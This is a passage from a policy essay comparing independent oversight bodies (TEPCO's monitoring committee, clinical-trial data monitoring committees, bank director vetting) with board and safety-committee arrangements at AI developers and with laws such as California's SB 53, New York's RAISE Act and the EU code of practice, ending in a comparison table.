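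The Japanese state took a majority of TEPCO's votes in 2012, and the company gave outsiders most of the seats on its board. It also created a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee of outside experts, chaired by Dale Klein, a former head of the American nuclear regulator. The committee clearly had expertise, but TEPCO chose its members, and they could only advise the board.

More problems followed. In 2015 TEPCO admitted that it had known for months that contaminated rainwater was draining into the sea and had not disclosed it. From 2021 until December 2023, Japan's regulator barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because of security failures. An outside majority and a distinguished committee evidently did not change habits throughout the company. The regulator could at least keep the plant shut until TEPCO fixed the security failures.

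TEPCO's stockholders had less success in court than Boeing's. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion, but a higher court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the tsunami was not foreseeable enough to make them liable.

### Clinical trials: a committee that sees the results first

Patients and doctors in a large drug trial usually don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but a data monitoring committee does. It consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician, who examine the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it if the drug is harming people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong.

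The drug company or other sponsor of a clinical trial chooses and pays the members of the trial's data monitoring committee. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance calls for members without significant financial interests in the outcome, which excludes the sponsor's employees and people who own a lot of its shares. The committee reports to the sponsor, which makes the final decision and could in principle replace the members. Replacing them mid-trial would look very bad to regulators, who can stop the trial themselves.

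In December 2006 a monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 among those not taking it. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug but abandoned it straight away. It had little choice, because no regulator would have approved the drug with those figures.

Monitoring committees agree in advance on much of how they will decide, because checking the results repeatedly makes them more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference at one look, five looks at the accumulating results raise that chance to about 14%. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence early on. In one common design with two looks, the difference at the halfway point must be so large that chance would produce it only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 4.8% at the end. Members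 rely more on their own judgment when assessing signs of harm.

A drug trial's monitoring plan is written before the results come in. An AI developer's safety committee could also agree before testing which results would stop a release, when nobody yet knows what a delay would cost. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attempts this, but it was still incomplete when the company assessed Astra.

A monitoring committee can also embarrass a sponsor that misuses trial results. In March 2021 the committee for AstraZeneca's American trial of a covid vaccine complained to the company and to US health officials that the company's announcement relied on outdated figures. The officials made the dispute public within a day, and the company soon published a slightly lower estimate of how well the vaccine worked.

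The comparison between clinical trials and AI has limits. A trial has a group that doesn't get the drug and an agreed way to count deaths, but there is no world without the new AI model to compare with ours. Small early trials often have no monitoring committee, even though a drug's first use in people can be dangerous. The Hugging Face incident exposed a similar gap in the oversight of OpenAI's tests.

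### What AI laws ask of boards

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require independent directors or a safety committee. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance, and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it.

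That duty could matter more than it seems to. Boeing's directors never received employees' warnings about the 737 MAX, but an AI company's directors can't claim the same if the law requires that they receive such warnings four times a year. A stockholder could later use the reports as evidence that the board knew. Blue Bell and Boeing were also violating outside safety rules or risking violations, and SB 53 gives AI developers some outside rules to follow.

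New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, but it sets no rules on who sits on the board.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety committee. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and to give whoever is responsible adequate resources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the safety chapter. The code is voluntary and does not define independence as strictly as a stock exchange does. No regulator vets the directors under any of these three sets of rules.

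### The case against copying them

A serious objection to strict vetting is that few people understand advanced AI well, have no tie to a developer and want a part-time job with heavy responsibilities. A regulator that vetted them as strictly as the ECB vets bankers might reject most of the candidates who could tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one. Large developers can handle the paperwork, but smaller ones might struggle, which would help the leading companies keep their lead.

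Overseers can also come to share the outlook of the companies they watch, a problem known as capture. INPO depends on nuclear operators for its funding and many of its inspectors. According to the complaint in the Boeing case, the FAA often let Boeing regulate itself, and a Boeing pilot boasted of using "jedi mind tricks" on the agency. Capture is at least as likely in AI, where officials depend on developers for information and may hope to work for them. A government that approved directors could also favour people who agreed with it on matters unrelated to safety.

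Failures have happened despite independent oversight. Wells Fargo had a lead independent director, Boeing had a safety committee when the panel blew out, and TEPCO had its outside experts. But these failures alone don't show whether oversight works, because people rarely hear about accidents that an inspector prevented. The torcetrapib trial is an exception because it counted the deaths in both groups. American reactors have also had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO's founding, though stricter regulation and better training may deserve as much of the credit.

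These cases are a reason not to rely on a board alone. Regulators could stop Wells Fargo from growing, Boeing from producing and TEPCO from operating until they improved. California's agreement with OpenAI gives the state some power of this kind, but Anthropic is subject to nothing comparable. An AI company that copied Boeing's committee without a regulator like the FAA would therefore leave out an important part of the model.

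The table sets the two AI companies beside these fields.

| Overseer | Who chooses or vets | Expertise required | Reports to | Who can remove | Power to stop the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of large euro-area banks | The bank chooses; the ECB and national regulators vet | Relevant senior experience | Shareholders; answerable to regulators | Shareholders or the ECB | Yes, as a board |
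| Chairs and committee chairs of British banks | The bank chooses; regulators approve | Fitness for the particular role | The board; answerable to regulators | Shareholders; regulators can withdraw approval | Yes, with the rest of the board |
| Directors of large US banks | The bank; regulators only if it is in trouble | One risk expert on the risk committee | Shareholders; answerable to regulators | Shareholders, or regulators for misconduct | Yes, as a board |
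| Boeing's safety committee | Boeing's board | Aviation or safety, "to the extent possible" | Boeing's board | Boeing's board | No; it recommends |
| INPO's inspectors | INPO | Running nuclear plants | The operator's chief executive | INPO | No; the regulator can shut a plant |
| TEPCO's monitoring committee | TEPCO | Chosen for outside expertise | TEPCO's board | TEPCO | No; it advised |
| Data monitoring committees | The trial's sponsor, following FDA guidance | Medicine and statistics | The sponsor | The sponsor | No; it recommends, and the FDA can stop a trial |
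| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board | None published | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Yes; it can halt a release |
| Anthropic's trust-appointed directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None published | The trust elects them | The trust | Yes, if they have a majority of the board |
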